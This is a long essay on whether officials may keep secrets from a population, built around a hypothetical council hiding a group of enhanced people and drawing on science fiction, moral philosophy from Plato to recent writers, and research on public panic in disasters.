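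Karellen hides the Overlords' purpose for longer than he hides their appearance. The Overlords serve a collective mind, the Overmind, and are looking after humanity until its children change into something that can join the Overmind. Stanford Law School says this change probably starts about forty years after the Overlords reveal themselves. Karellen explains the change only once it has begun. The parents lose their children and have no more, and humanity dies out.

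The first disclosure made the remaining secret easier to keep. People had braced themselves for fifty years, found that the Overlords were ugly but kind, and largely stopped asking about their purpose.

If nobody could have prevented the change, earlier news might only have spoiled some happy decades, which is much the same defence Miss Emily offers in Ishiguro's novel. But couples who knew might have decided against having children, and the Overlords' mission depended on those children, so the Overlords' interests and the parents' were opposed on that point. Readers still disagree about whether the ending is happy. The reviewer in *Wow Wait What Wow Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (2012) finds it horrifying, but the reviewer's husband has thought it happy since he was twelve.

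### The war that had ended

In Philip K. Dick's *The Penultimate Truth* (1964), the secret clearly serves the rulers. Most people live in underground shelters called ant tanks, where they build robots for a war between two great blocs. The war ended thirteen years ago, and the ruling groups of both sides live on private estates on the surface, with the robots as servants and guards. People in the shelters watch broadcasts by their leader, Talbot Yancy, who describes the devastation above and demands more production. Yancy is a mechanical dummy, and propagandists write his speeches.

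The lie is partly true, because parts of the surface are still radioactive. The authorities can dissolve a tank that misses its quota, and people who reach the surface end up confined to apartment blocks, where they cannot easily tell anyone below what they have found. Nicholas St. James, the president of one tank, digs his way out only because the other residents threaten him with a bomb if he won't go and find the artificial pancreas his chief mechanic needs.

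After a struggle among the rulers, a Yancy broadcast announces that the war is over and promises a gradual return to the surface, without mentioning the thirteen years of deception. Joseph Adams, one of the speechwriters, worries about how to explain the forests and well-kept estates that people will see when they come up. Nicholas suggests that the authorities could blame radiation and say they invented the war to stop people from leaving too soon. Adams thinks this can be made persuasive. A protective motive is easy to claim afterwards, which is a reason to give little weight to one that the keepers of a secret first mention when they have to explain themselves.

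Dick had used a similar plot in "The Defenders" (1953), where the robots stop fighting as soon as the humans have gone underground. They fake the war on film so that both sides will stay below until they no longer want to fight. They lie to save lives, unlike the rulers in the novel, who lie for the sake of their estates. Someone in a shelter would see much the same pictures in either case and could not tell from them whether her keepers meant well.

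### The woman who has to tell the others

In Octavia E. Butler's *Dawn* (1987), the rulers almost completely control the order in which humans learn the facts. Lilith Iyapo wakes in a cell after a nuclear war. She has woken there before, and each time a voice has asked her questions without answering hers. Her captors are the Oankali, aliens who rescued the survivors. One of them, Jdahya, comes into the room and stays until she can bear to look at him. He tells her that she is on a ship and that about two and a half centuries have passed. The Oankali live by trading genes with the species they meet, and they will return humans to Earth only on the condition that human children will be partly Oankali.

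The slow pace is partly considerate, because Lilith panics at the sight of Jdahya and gets used to him only gradually. But she cannot leave, compare notes with anyone or look anything up, so she learns each fact only when the Oankali judge she is ready for it.

The Oankali then make Lilith their messenger. She must wake about forty people and prepare them to live on Earth again. She reads their files and chooses a few to wake first. The Oankali have made her unusually strong, and she can open walls that nobody else can. These abilities protect her but also make her hard to believe. Some of those she wakes doubt that they are on a ship, and some suspect that she is a collaborator or not human. When the Oankali move the group to an artificial forest on board, several people run away, convinced that they are already on Earth. One of the group later kills Lilith's lover.

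Like Lilith, Heinlein's Howard Families told the truth and could not prove it, but they could at least speak for themselves. Lilith has to deliver news on behalf of the people it benefits. A council might put a spokeswoman in the same position if it sent her out alone, well briefed, with files on her audience and privileges the audience lacked.

The concealment in Butler's novel serves both sides. The survivors would have died without the Oankali, and the Oankali want human genes. The Oankali also sincerely believe that humans would destroy themselves again because they are both intelligent and hierarchical. But they are so confident that they understand humans better than humans understand themselves that they see little reason to ask them what they want. At the end of the novel, Lilith's Oankali partner makes her pregnant without her consent and tells her that she was ready for a child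 but would never have said so.

### People who know that something is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, invented a society whose members know that information is being kept from them and put up with it. He introduced dath ilan in an April Fool's Day post, claiming to come from there, and later used it in long collaborative stories. LessWrong's *Dath Ilan*, a wiki page that he helped edit, describes a single civilisation of a billion highly intelligent people who are very good at cooperating. They have cut themselves off from their past by hiding all the old books and mothballing the old cities. According to Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, the reasons are also secret. This is close to second-order publicity, meaning open public agreement on which kinds of thing may be kept secret.

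A group called the Keepers looks after dangerous knowledge and acts as a counterweight to the world government. The woman who first thinks of nuclear weapons goes to the Keepers before she tells the government. A few generations before the main stories, the highest Keeper meets the nine chief legislators in secret and then addresses a closed session of all 324 representatives. The Keeper tells these elected politicians, but not the public, that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than anyone hoped and that there must be controls and halts.

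Ordinary citizens have some checks too. They hold an annual festival for overthrowing the government, and they have prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* quotes a character who is reassured by the high odds on a distant event because the market is marked as open to Keepers, so its price takes into account what they know and he cannot see.

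The arrangement seems to serve everyone, but mainly because Yudkowsky made the Keepers honest and the citizens clever. The citizens would find it hard to check the bargain, since records of how earlier secret-keepers behaved would be among the things they gave up. The missing history is also useful for the plot because, according to LessWrong, it means that characters who land in less orderly worlds have to learn from experience what those worlds are like.

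In Brennan's fan fiction *dark ilan*, a cheese inspector named Vellam has an insight about artificial general intelligence and keeps it to himself for two years. When he reports that he has uncovered a conspiracy, he goes to live in the secret AI laboratory at the heart of it, because he prefers isolation to inspecting more cheese. Ira Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970) has a harsher version, in which the hidden rulers of a drugged, computer-run world steer the most resourceful rebels to their headquarters and invite them to join. Both methods protect a secret without killing anyone, by taking in the people who could have told everyone else.

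### Could the ruled still refuse?

By the time Clarke's humans learn why the Overlords came, they have nothing left to decide. When the Overlords showed themselves, fifty years after promising to, people could still have objected to Karellen's rule, though perhaps not ended it. Calvin tells Byerley that nobody can stop the Machines because they control the economy, and any attempt to resist would give them more data. Lilith refuses again and again, but the Oankali have made humans unable to have children without their help. In the next book, some humans get a real chance to refuse, by settling on Mars and having fully human children, but only because the Oankali agree to it.

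Dick's workers are in a stronger position because they could have stopped building robots at any time in those thirteen years, which is why the rulers lied to them. Byerley needed the punch because his voters could have rejected him too. Dath ilan's citizens can overthrow their government and even practise it, but they would have to decide whether to do so without knowing what the Keepers were guarding against.

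It is therefore easier to believe that secrecy protects the ruled when they could not have changed anything, as with the children in Clarke's novel, but by then there is also much less point in telling them. When people can still change the outcome, as the council's voters can, keeping the secret from them takes away their decision, whatever the motive.

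## Can it be right to keep a population in the dark?

A councillor could admit that silence takes a decision away from the voters and still defend the silence by arguing that a frightened crowd might kill three hundred innocent people. Philosophers have argued about such defences since Plato, mostly asking whether a secret policy can be morally right. But a government also needs the authority to impose a policy secretly, and officials may lack that authority even when they are correct about what would be best.

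### Plato's noble lie

In Book III of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates describes an ideal city of rulers, soldiers, and farmers and craftsmen. He wants everyone to believe a story about their origins. In the story, the citizens grew inside the earth, so they should defend it as their mother and treat one another as brothers. The god who made them mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into everybody else. Socrates hopes to convince even the rulers. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, but thinks their descendants might.

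The Greek phrase translated as "noble lie" in Plato's Republic can also mean something like a grand fiction, and some scholars think Socrates wanted a founding myth more than a deception. That reading doesn't explain away the deception in Book V, where the rulers secretly breed the citizens. They want the best men and women to have children together as often as possible, so they hold festivals where a rigged lottery assigns partners. Citizens who draw badly blame their luck instead of the rulers.

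Socrates compares useful lies to a drug that only doctors should handle. The comparison holds only if the rulers know what is good for the city and gain nothing from the lie. Plato tries to ensure this by educating them for decades and forbidding them to own land or money. The council has had no such training, and some of its members stand to gain from delay.

The council's secret also differs from the story of the metals. Everyone in Plato's city knows who rules, and the story only gives a false reason for it. A council that followed his example would announce that the enhanced were taking over and claim that a god had chosen them. Plato's rulers must also promote a craftsman's child who turns out to have gold in her, whereas in the council's country a child whose grandparents stayed out of the breeding programme has no such way to join the rulers.

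### Kant's test and the police raid

Immanuel Kant came close to the opposite view in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). "All actions relating to the right of other human beings are wrong," he writes, "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity." A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. An official who hides a bribe might act on the maxim "I will take money for contracts when nobody can find out", and he could hardly make that principle public.

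According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's test applies to the maxim, or principle, behind an act, so officials may keep the act itself secret if they could announce the maxim. A maxim that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes may still be unjust for some other reason. Kant has an ideal, rational public in mind, so an opinion poll couldn't settle whether a maxim passes.

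A maxim can fail Kant's publicity test because announcing it would defeat its purpose or because everyone would oppose it. Kant attributes this opposition to the injustice the maxim threatens to everyone. He gives the example of a small state that divides a larger neighbour's territory. If the large state announced that it would absorb any small state in that position, the small states would unite or other powers would compete for the territory. Kant takes this as a sign that the policy is illegitimate.

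But decent plans can also fail because they are announced. Suppose the police plan to raid a mafia's houses on Tuesday. If they publish the plan, the houses will be empty, yet nobody would call the raid unjust for that reason. The police can avoid this problem by stating their principle more generally: "We search suspects' houses without warning when a judge allows it." That principle still works when criminals can read it in the statute book.

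The result of this test depends on how generally the maxim is worded. Suppose that courts aim at keeping the peace, but that people accept verdicts more readily if they think the courts aim at justice. The maxim "We pretend to seek justice in order to keep the peace" would defeat itself if it were public, but the same practice could be publicly described as "Officials may let people mistake one legitimate goal for another" without that problem. The encyclopedia takes this example from the legal philosopher David Luban and concludes that the test excludes too much if maxims are very specific and too little if they are very general. Kant does not say how general a maxim should be, so the council could pass easily by calling its maxim "do what is best for the country".

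A ruler's power also distorts the result of the test. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, since publishing the threat would not weaken it. By that reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims he can publish without harming his plans. If the council only had to show that publicity would not frustrate its plans, it would pass the test more easily every year. Announcing today that the enhanced will hold all the senior posts might lose them the next election, while the same announcement in eight years might change nothing.

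According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban suggests a repair in which frustration is evidence of injustice only if whatever causes it is at least partly justified. The mafiosi have no good moral reason to avoid the police, but small states have one to resist annexation.

With this repair, the parts of the council's secret can be judged separately. One part follows the maxim "hide who is enhanced while people would kill them for it". Publishing a list of names would help the killers, who have no justification, so this part isn't wrong just because publicity would ruin it. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about the hiding place of a writer under unjust threat. But the council also follows the maxim "hide a change in who governs until nobody can oppose it". Publishing that would lead voters to oppose the change, as they are entitled to.

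The council could not dismiss the voters' opposition as mere prejudice. Some of it would be prejudice, but Luban requires only that the opposition be partly justified, and a voter who objects to being governed permanently by a group she can never join has a reasonable complaint even if she also dislikes her enhanced neighbour. The council can therefore defend hiding the names, but not the change of control.

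### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave secrecy its most systematic defence in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. If secrecy affects how much happiness an act produces, it can affect whether the act is right. An act may be right only if hardly anyone learns of it, and it may be right to teach one group of people what it would be wrong to teach another.

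Sidgwick illustrates this with celibacy and lying, both of which would be disastrous if everyone practised them. Society can openly permit celibacy, because most people will still want to marry after they learn that they need not. The feeling that lying is wrong is weaker. Once people generally accept that they may lie when they like, Sidgwick expects the feeling to fade and lying to spread. A utilitarian who thinks a particular lie is justified therefore has a reason to hide both the lie and the principle that justifies it.

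Sidgwick then applies the same reasoning to his own doctrine. If ordinary people believed that secrecy can make an act right, they would misuse the idea. He concludes that this belief "should itself be kept comparatively secret", and that it may be best if most people reject it. This is esoteric morality, the view that an act may be right only if it, or the principle behind it, stays secret from most people.

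Sidgwick's argument depends on a low opinion of the public, because he worries that people would apply complicated rules badly and stretch the exceptions. He thinks a community of enlightened utilitarians would not need to hide the truth about lying. The philosopher Adrian Piper doubts that even this community could do without secrecy, because nobody could rely on a promise if everyone knew that others kept promises only when the utilitarian calculation favoured it.

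Sidgwick's argument gives the council its best chance of justifying silence, because it lets the council compare results. Suppose the council thinks an announcement now carries a one in ten chance of a massacre in which all three hundred die, or thirty expected deaths. Suppose also that if someone exposes the secret during the eight years, the crowd will be angrier and the chance of a massacre will be three in ten, or ninety expected deaths. Silence then saves lives only if the chance of exposure is below one in three. If that chance is one in five, silence leads to eighteen expected deaths, fewer than the thirty from an announcement, but if it is one in two, silence leads to forty-five.

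These figures are invented, and the council's own estimates would not be much better. The calculation also leaves out the loss to nine million people who would vote without knowing what the election was about. A utilitarian would have to count that loss, along with the risk that the enhanced govern badly and nobody can remove them. The positions of the twelve people estimating all this depend on the answer. Sidgwick's principle may be true and still be dangerous advice for a council. He would probably have agreed, since he wanted few people to hear of it.

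### Government House and its defenders

Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. Under it, an educated elite decides what is good for people and teaches them a simpler morality that keeps them in order. Luban thinks the label is too kind to Sidgwick. A colonial governor might keep his principles to himself, but Sidgwick also wants to hide that anyone is withholding principles. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism". The secret about morality is a deep one because outsiders have no reason to look for it.

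A utilitarian can answer the charges of elitism and deception by saying that both are wrong when they do more harm than good, and that sometimes they don't. De Lazari-Radek and Singer take this position in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). Consequentialists judge acts by their results, whether or not they measure those results in happiness, and the two philosophers hold that this implies some acts are right if done in secret but wrong if done openly. They add that accepting this makes it easier to explain why people should be consequentialists even while disapproving of some of the theory's implications. That disapproval may be a useful habit that nobody should try to change.

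Defending secrecy in print makes the defender harder to trust. *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, explains changes in Singer's public moral views as a noble lie. Caplan thinks Singer tells people they may give less to charity than his theory requires to avoid putting them off giving. Singer may have changed his mind or judged that a milder standard works better. But a reader who knows he has defended esoteric morality cannot easily tell, since a sincere statement and a strategic one would look the same. The council would face the same problem when it finally told the population. It would first assure people that it had now told them everything, and its record of secrecy would give them reason to doubt that.

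In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker replied to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who attack his *Ideal Code, Real World*. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, so he judges acts by rules, and rules by what would happen if people generally accepted them. Such rules must be suitable to be "widely known and explicitly recognized", taught to children and used to justify one's conduct to others. He notes that judging every act directly by its consequences has an odd result. Blaming and punishing are acts too, so it might be right to punish someone for doing the right thing. On this view, the country might be right to imprison the councillors when it found out they had kept silent, even if their silence was right.

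That is consistent, but it means the councillors could not use their real reason as a defence in court. Hooker's approach also gives them a practical test, which is to imagine a school teaching children that officials may hide a change in who governs whenever they expect good results. Children who accepted this lesson would have no reason to trust any later statement about who was in charge. A rule allowing officials to withhold the names of people in danger, for a limited time and with oversight, would do much less damage.

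Hooker notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that there are strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. His disagreement with them is about exceptions, so it is narrower than the titles suggest. The council would have to show, at least to itself, that its case was an exception.

### Is some esoteric morality unavoidable?

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that moral theories should not have to meet a publicity requirement. The mildest version he describes rules out any theory that could ever require everyone not to accept it. A stricter version rules out any theory that could ever require even one person not to accept it. The strictest comes from John Rawls, who wanted principles of justice that everyone accepts and knows the others accept.

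Eggleston thinks the usual arguments for these requirements fail. Kurt Baier, for instance, wrote that "esoteric morality" is a contradiction in terms. Eggleston borrows Samuel Scheffler's reply that a definition cannot settle the matter. If the word "morality" excludes secret principles, the utilitarian can give up the word and ask whether moral principles are any better than his. Eggleston adds his own objection that even the most plausible version of the requirement assumes what it is supposed to prove and demands too much.

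The stricter version of the requirement seems to rule out nearly every theory that gives any weight to consequences, because it covers any circumstances that may arise. In one invented case, a kidnapper will release a thousand hostages only if a schoolteacher stops believing that people should keep their promises. Any theory that gives much weight to saving lives implies that she should stop believing this if she can, even if the theory also implies that people should keep their promises.

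This is a fair point against using publicity to dismiss utilitarianism quickly, but it gives the council very little support. A strange case in which one teacher should not believe a theory doesn't show that nine million voters should not know who governs them. The council is also hiding facts, while the philosophers are mostly arguing about hiding principles. Its members could hold ordinary moral views, publish them, and still keep three hundred names secret. They need an esoteric morality only if they must also hide the principle behind the secrecy, as they would if that principle was to wait until nobody could object.

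Michael Cholbi's objection to esoteric morality (2020) would trouble the council more. Cholbi concedes that utilitarians can answer most of the familiar complaints, including the charge that esoteric morality is deceptive, but his own complaint is about evidence. When people act on a moral theory, some benefit and others bear burdens, and somebody has to judge whether the distribution is reasonable. The people who bear a burden know things about it that others cannot work out from a description. Someone who has never belonged to a persecuted group may understand that shopkeepers watch its members and still misjudge what it is like to be watched day after day.

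Cholbi accepts that the people affected can be wrong about their burdens. Scrooge, for example, is sincere but wrong in finding ordinary decency too demanding. But an inquiry that leaves out their testimony lacks evidence it needs. A utilitarian can't dismiss that objection as somebody else's moral prejudice, because his own calculation uses the same evidence. Cholbi also argues that the whole of a theory must be open to scrutiny because its parts depend on one another. This step is less secure, because an elite might ask people about their burdens and revise its theory accordingly without ever telling them what the theory was.

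The council has not even done that. It has guessed how citizens would feel about power passing to a group they have never heard of. It could commission a survey about an imaginary country, but respondents would not be thinking about their own daughter's chance of becoming a judge. It has also decided for the enhanced judge that she is better off not knowing what she is, though she could have told it whether that was true.

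### Necessity and authority

Even if the council has calculated correctly that silence would save lives, it still has to show that a government may act on that calculation without telling the people it governs. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska argues that necessity alone cannot give a government that authority.

Governments often appeal to necessity. Britain refused to release the minutes of Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq because, it said, ministers must be able to challenge one another in private. Poland would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had run secret prisons there, since its leaders saw the American alliance as protection against Russia. Gabriel Schoenfeld has defended the deep secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on the ground that a democracy's most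 basic business is to survive. (The project also comes up in disputes about building AGI in secret.)

The philosophical version of this defence is threshold deontology, the view that certain principles, such as accountability to citizens, bind a government until the harm of following them passes some threshold. Mokrosinska objects that the threshold will not stay fixed. When an unforeseen threat arises, officials have to reconsider the threshold and can argue for lowering it, and they can do so again at the next threat. She sees the same problem in emergency laws and cites the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, who asks readers to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law and then to imagine one that is not on the list. Britain's Information Commissioner made a similar complaint about the Cabinet minutes. If ministers treated most orders to release such papers as "exceptional" cases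 and vetoed them, the most important cases would always be exceptional.

Mokrosinska holds that political authority differs from mere power because principles limit it. If officials can always stretch a permission, it no longer limits them, so it can't be a source of authority.

The argument may be too strong, since some governments have declared emergencies and ended them on time. The slide is a danger but isn't certain. Still, the argument fits the council's position well. In its first year, the council might say that it is waiting until it can protect the enhanced. By the fifth, it could say that so many of them are in office that an announcement would bring down the government, an emergency that its own silence had created.

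Mokrosinska allows that secrecy without authority might still be vindicated, borrowing David Owen's distinction between justifying an act and vindicating it. A justification is a reason that people can give in advance. A vindicated act had no such reason and was still wrong, but all things considered there is no cause to regret it, and people may be glad that someone did it. The council might hope for this verdict in thirty years, if the country is peaceful and well run and the three hundred are alive, with grandchildren married to everyone else's. If citizens could then freely look back and say they were glad of the silence, they would vindicate it. They would still not have authorised it, and the council cannot act now on a verdict that citizens have not yet given.

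*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* starts from another feature of political authority, which is that it does not depend on content. People who accept a legislature's authority obey a law because the legislature passed it, without first deciding whether they agree with it. If authority comes from the source of a decision, hiding the source does more damage than hiding the details. Citizens who don't know the budget for spy satellites can still know who decided it. If the three hundred are settling policy at private monthly meetings, citizens are obeying a body they have never had a chance to accept. If the three hundred have never met and simply do their jobs, the ministers' authority is stronger, and the council is hiding a fact about the people in office.

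### What a public can agree to leave secret

Sissela Bok's *Secrets* (1982) helps explain why secrecy that seems innocent in a person can be objectionable in a government. She thinks people should have roughly equal control over what they hide and reveal about themselves. But she presumes against secrecy when it is combined with power over others, and the powerful must show why they need it. On this view, the judge may keep her medical history private without explaining why, but the council must justify keeping it secret and preventing everyone else from knowing that people like her are becoming judges.

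Bok also worries about what secrecy does to the people who keep the secret. They lose the criticism that would correct their mistakes, and their beliefs can harden without their noticing. The council's forecast that a crowd would kill the enhanced could be such a belief, repeated among twelve frightened people for eight years. The council needs evidence to know whether populations do react like that, but it has cut itself off from that evidence.

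In a 1996 book, as Pozen relates, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson used Scheppele's distinction to argue that governments that need secrets should prefer shallow ones. Citizens can at least challenge the keepers of a shallow secret and demand disclosure, but they are entirely at the mercy of those who keep a deep one. A deep secret also makes related information less likely to come out, because nobody is asking the questions that would reveal it.

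Thompson developed the idea in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Voters may want policies that work only in secret, and they may also want to hold officials to account for them. In a passage quoted by Sagar, Thompson wrote that this conflict "arises within the idea of the democratic process itself". According to *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, he offers two arguments for secrecy, necessity and "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Yudkowsky's dath ilan comes close to the second, a public agreement about secrets.

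Unmarked police cars are a simple example. Drivers don't know which cars they are, but everyone knows that the police use them, and parliament could end the practice. Refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists can pass the same test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such refusals don't conflict with Kant as long as the public can debate the permitted grounds and there are procedures for checking how they are used. Officials still hide whether a particular document exists, but unlike Sidgwick's enlightened few, they admit that they sometimes do this.

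A secrets act would not give the council this kind of consent, though the council might claim that it does, since its country presumably has one and voters presumably approve of it. A citizen who accepts that generals may hide their plans has not agreed that officials may hide a change in who commands the generals. A permission for "national security" is too vague for her to know that it could cover such a change.

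Second-order publicity works because the public can change its mind. If a secret removes the public's power to withdraw permission, an earlier agreement cannot keep the secret legitimate. This further limit matters more when control is changing hands. The council's citizens, for example, may lose that power before they learn why they would want it.

Several legal scholars object more strongly to deep secrets, whose existence is itself hidden, than to shallow ones. Scheppele thinks deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should forbid them unless there are strong reasons to allow them. Pozen mentions a surprise birthday party as an exception. This deep secret is kind, because the guest learns of it within days and loses nothing by the delay. Pozen finds many good arguments for state secrets but far fewer for deep ones. In *Secrecy and Separated Powers* (2007), Heidi Kitrosser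 argues that the American Constitution allows the political branches to keep only shallow secrets, and that outsiders must be able to check them by political means. Without such checks, knowing that a secret exists would be of little use.

### The council says nothing

Suppose the council carries out its original plan, staying silent for the full eight years and denying everything if a journalist asks. Its motive, to save lives, counts in its favour.

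That motive makes the council comparable to Plato's doctors, but the council cannot show that it has their knowledge or their lack of a personal stake in the result. Under Kant's test, as repaired by Luban, it may hide the names but not the transfer of power. Hooker would ask for a rule that the council could teach, and it has none. Cholbi's objection applies in full, since the people who would bear the burden don't know there is one to report. Thompson's defence through second-order publicity also fails, because no public agreement covers the secret.

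Sidgwick's defence may succeed, but only if the council is right about the danger of speaking and the small chance of exposure, and right that enhanced ministers whom nobody has knowingly chosen will govern well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would let the council argue that its case is the rare exception. Eggleston removes one general objection to the council's reasoning but adds nothing in its favour. Even if all the forecasts come true, Mokrosinska would say that the council acted without authority and might one day be forgiven.

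### The council admits to a secret

Now suppose the chairman goes to parliament instead. She says the government is withholding facts about a group of people who are gaining public office, and that publishing their identities could get people killed. She promises to disclose everything except the names in eighteen months, which leaves another eighteen months before the election. Until then, a retired judge chosen jointly by the government and the opposition will read the whole file. The judge may hire investigators, report to parliament and publish early if the council abuses the arrangement or misses the date.

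The chairman has to be this specific. If she said only that the government keeps some secrets for security reasons, this secret would be as deep as before. Parliament must also vote on the plan, because making an announcement informs people without seeking their agreement.

This version comes much closer to passing Kant's publicity test. The council can publish its maxim, which is to withhold dangerous details for a fixed time before an election and under independent review, and the chairman has in effect just done so. Luban holds that the best way to get policies that could survive publicity is to make publicity likely, which the reviewer and the date both do. Hooker's imagined school could teach the rule. Citizens can challenge the people keeping the secret, as Gutmann and Thompson require, by demanding an earlier date or voting the council out. The reviewer also gives the council a way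 to meet Bok's burden of proof without revealing the names.

This only partly answers Cholbi's complaint, because people can now say how they feel about waiting, but not about enhanced ministers they haven't heard of. Mokrosinska's worry about sliding thresholds also applies again if the council can postpone the date whenever it declares an emergency. To prevent that, Parliament would have to decide on any extension, and the reviewer would have to be free to tell it that the emergency was an excuse. A delay as long as Karellen's fifty years would also defeat the purpose.

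Some advocates of open government would still object. The National Security Archive's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) reports that Pozen's remedies are general disclosure of secret activities and oversight by other branches and agencies. The archive, which works to get official documents released, is troubled that he accepts so much middle ground between full exposure and total concealment. A council could misuse that middle ground by choosing a tired reviewer or burying the reports.

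Sidgwick might object for the opposite reason. In her statement, the chairman tells people to be afraid without saying of whom. They may decide that she means immigrants or a religious minority, and attack people who have nothing to do with the three hundred. Partial disclosure could therefore lead to more deaths than either silence or full disclosure, in which case a utilitarian would have to reject the arrangement that the other arguments support. The council could reduce this risk by saying at once that the group is enhanced and keeping only the names and the details of their abilities secret. People would then be less likely to attack the wrong minority but more likely to attack the enhanced.

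If the council has good evidence that any statement would start killings the same day, it has a case for a short period of complete silence while it arranges guards and safe houses. It should tell the reviewer from the start, so that someone outside the council can judge when the arrangements are finished. Protecting three hundred people might take weeks or even a few months, and the council would have to explain to the reviewer why it was asking for eight years.

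## How do people react when they are told?

The council's best argument for silence is its prediction that if nine million people learn about the enhanced, enough of them will panic to make the announcement a disaster. Adama and Roslin kept quiet in *Battlestar Galactica* for a similar reason, and so have real officials. Since the Second World War, social scientists have studied how people behave in emergencies, so the council can check part of its prediction against their research.

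The word "panic" often covers three different reactions. People may be so frightened that they act recklessly. They may trust the enhanced less than before, without being frightened. Or they may be angry with the council for keeping the secret. A crowd that boos a minister at a railway station the next morning could be distrustful or angry, but it isn't panicking.

### Panic in fires and air raids

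In the 1950 film *Panic in the Streets*, experts try to stop a deadly disease in New Orleans without letting the city or the press find out. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) finds the same plot in the disaster films that followed, where the public riots or fights over supplies if the experts fail.

Sociologists who study real disasters have found little panic. *Panic* (Clarke, 2002) starts from the dictionary definition, excessive fear that leads to reckless efforts to reach safety, and notes that the popular version adds selfishness. People in disasters are often afraid but rarely reckless. American researchers who studied bombed German and Japanese cities after World War II found terror and anguish but little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies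 he could think of only "a very few marginal instances" of panic.

One of Clarke's cases is a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club that killed 165 people. About 1,200 had been in a room with three exits. When staff told them to leave, most lined up calmly at the two side doors. Some screamed and pushed once smoke and flames came in, but they did not attack the people in front of them. Clarke thinks more would have escaped if they had felt urgency sooner, which is a reason for officials not to delay a warning to keep people calm.

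Survivors also use the word "panic" loosely. After an airliner crashed and caught fire at Little Rock in 1999, one passenger told investigators that "panic set in". He then described trying to widen a hole in the fuselage with several other men, and letting a flight attendant and six to eight other people out before him. He was probably reporting what he felt, so eyewitness accounts of panic are poor evidence of how people behaved.

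Clarke admits that nobody has fully surveyed disasters, so no statistics show that panic is rare. He also accepts that some stampedes are real. But people can blame panic for deaths that had other causes. About 130 people died at a football match in Ghana in 2001 after police fired tear gas into a crowd of about 30,000 and the exits were locked.

This research is less reassuring for the council than it first looks, because the council fears that people will kill their neighbours, not that they will trample one another on the way out of a building. Clarke explains good behaviour in disasters partly by the fact that an external threat gives people a sense of belonging together. News about the enhanced would point to a threat inside the community, so the same effect might divide people. Clarke also sets aside "moral panics", such as scares about witches, where moral feelings drive the overreaction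 more than any actual danger does, and these are much closer to what the council fears than a nightclub fire is.

The early weeks of COVID-19 in China are a more worrying comparison. *The manifestation and causes of public panic* describes growing alarm that focused on fellow citizens from Wuhan because they might be carrying the virus. But accurate information was also slow to arrive, so it's unclear whether people were reacting to the news or to the lack of it.

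The council can therefore stop worrying about a stampede, but it still has to consider the risk of a massacre. To assess that risk, it would need to study how persecutions start, which most of the disaster researchers' 700 field studies do not cover.

### Officials who fear panic

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, representatives of the power company did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious it was. They were trying, in words Clarke quotes, to "ease the level of panic and concern". Clarke and Caron Chess later proposed, in *Elites and Panic* (2008), that elites can fear panic, cause it, and panic themselves. They draw on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, among other examples, and call their argument "evocative, not definitive".

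All three might apply to the council. It fears a crowd, it could create one with a clumsy half-announcement, and its twelve members could be the ones who panic.

Staff who manage emergencies often share the fear. According to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, stewards at public events use code words to tell one another about a fire so that the audience won't understand. This can leave the audience less time to get out.

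There is stronger evidence that the public seldom panics than that officials' mistaken beliefs about panic cause deaths. Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini (2026), in *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making*, reviewed 21 studies, 14 of which discussed the belief that the public will panic. They conclude that belief in disaster myths encourages officials to centralise control and restrict information, which undermines trust. But 13 of the 21 studies were theoretical, and only one directly compared the emergency responses preferred by people who held these beliefs with those preferred by people who didn't.

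Secrecy can plausibly produce disorder without any panic. In chemical or radiological incidents, emergency workers may have to ask people to undress and wash. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/ Nuclear Incident* reports that people in small incidents may refuse if nobody has told them enough about why they need to. Such a refusal is not irrational, but an official who expected panic may see it as proof that he was right to say little.

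The council could make this mistake as well. Suppose it quietly puts guards outside three hundred houses. The neighbours will wonder why, and some of their guesses will be worse than the truth. If a crowd then gathers outside the judge's house because people haven't been told the facts, the council may decide that the public can't be trusted with them.

### The Martians of 1938

People who expect panic have a famous example in Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which the American network CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938. It used simulated news reports to describe Martians landing near Princeton and advancing on New York. According to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*, listeners were used to hearing real bulletins interrupt programmes because of a war scare in Europe in the previous months. In the legend, Americans fled their homes in terror.

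The legend gained scholarly support from *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), a study credited to the psychologist Hadley Cantril. *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) describes the bitter dispute between Cantril and his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld over credit for the study. Cantril estimated that at least 1.2 million listeners were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited", though "excited" could include people who were enjoying the play. Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* explains that he never defined these terms, and that even on his figures most of the audience was neither panicking nor afraid.

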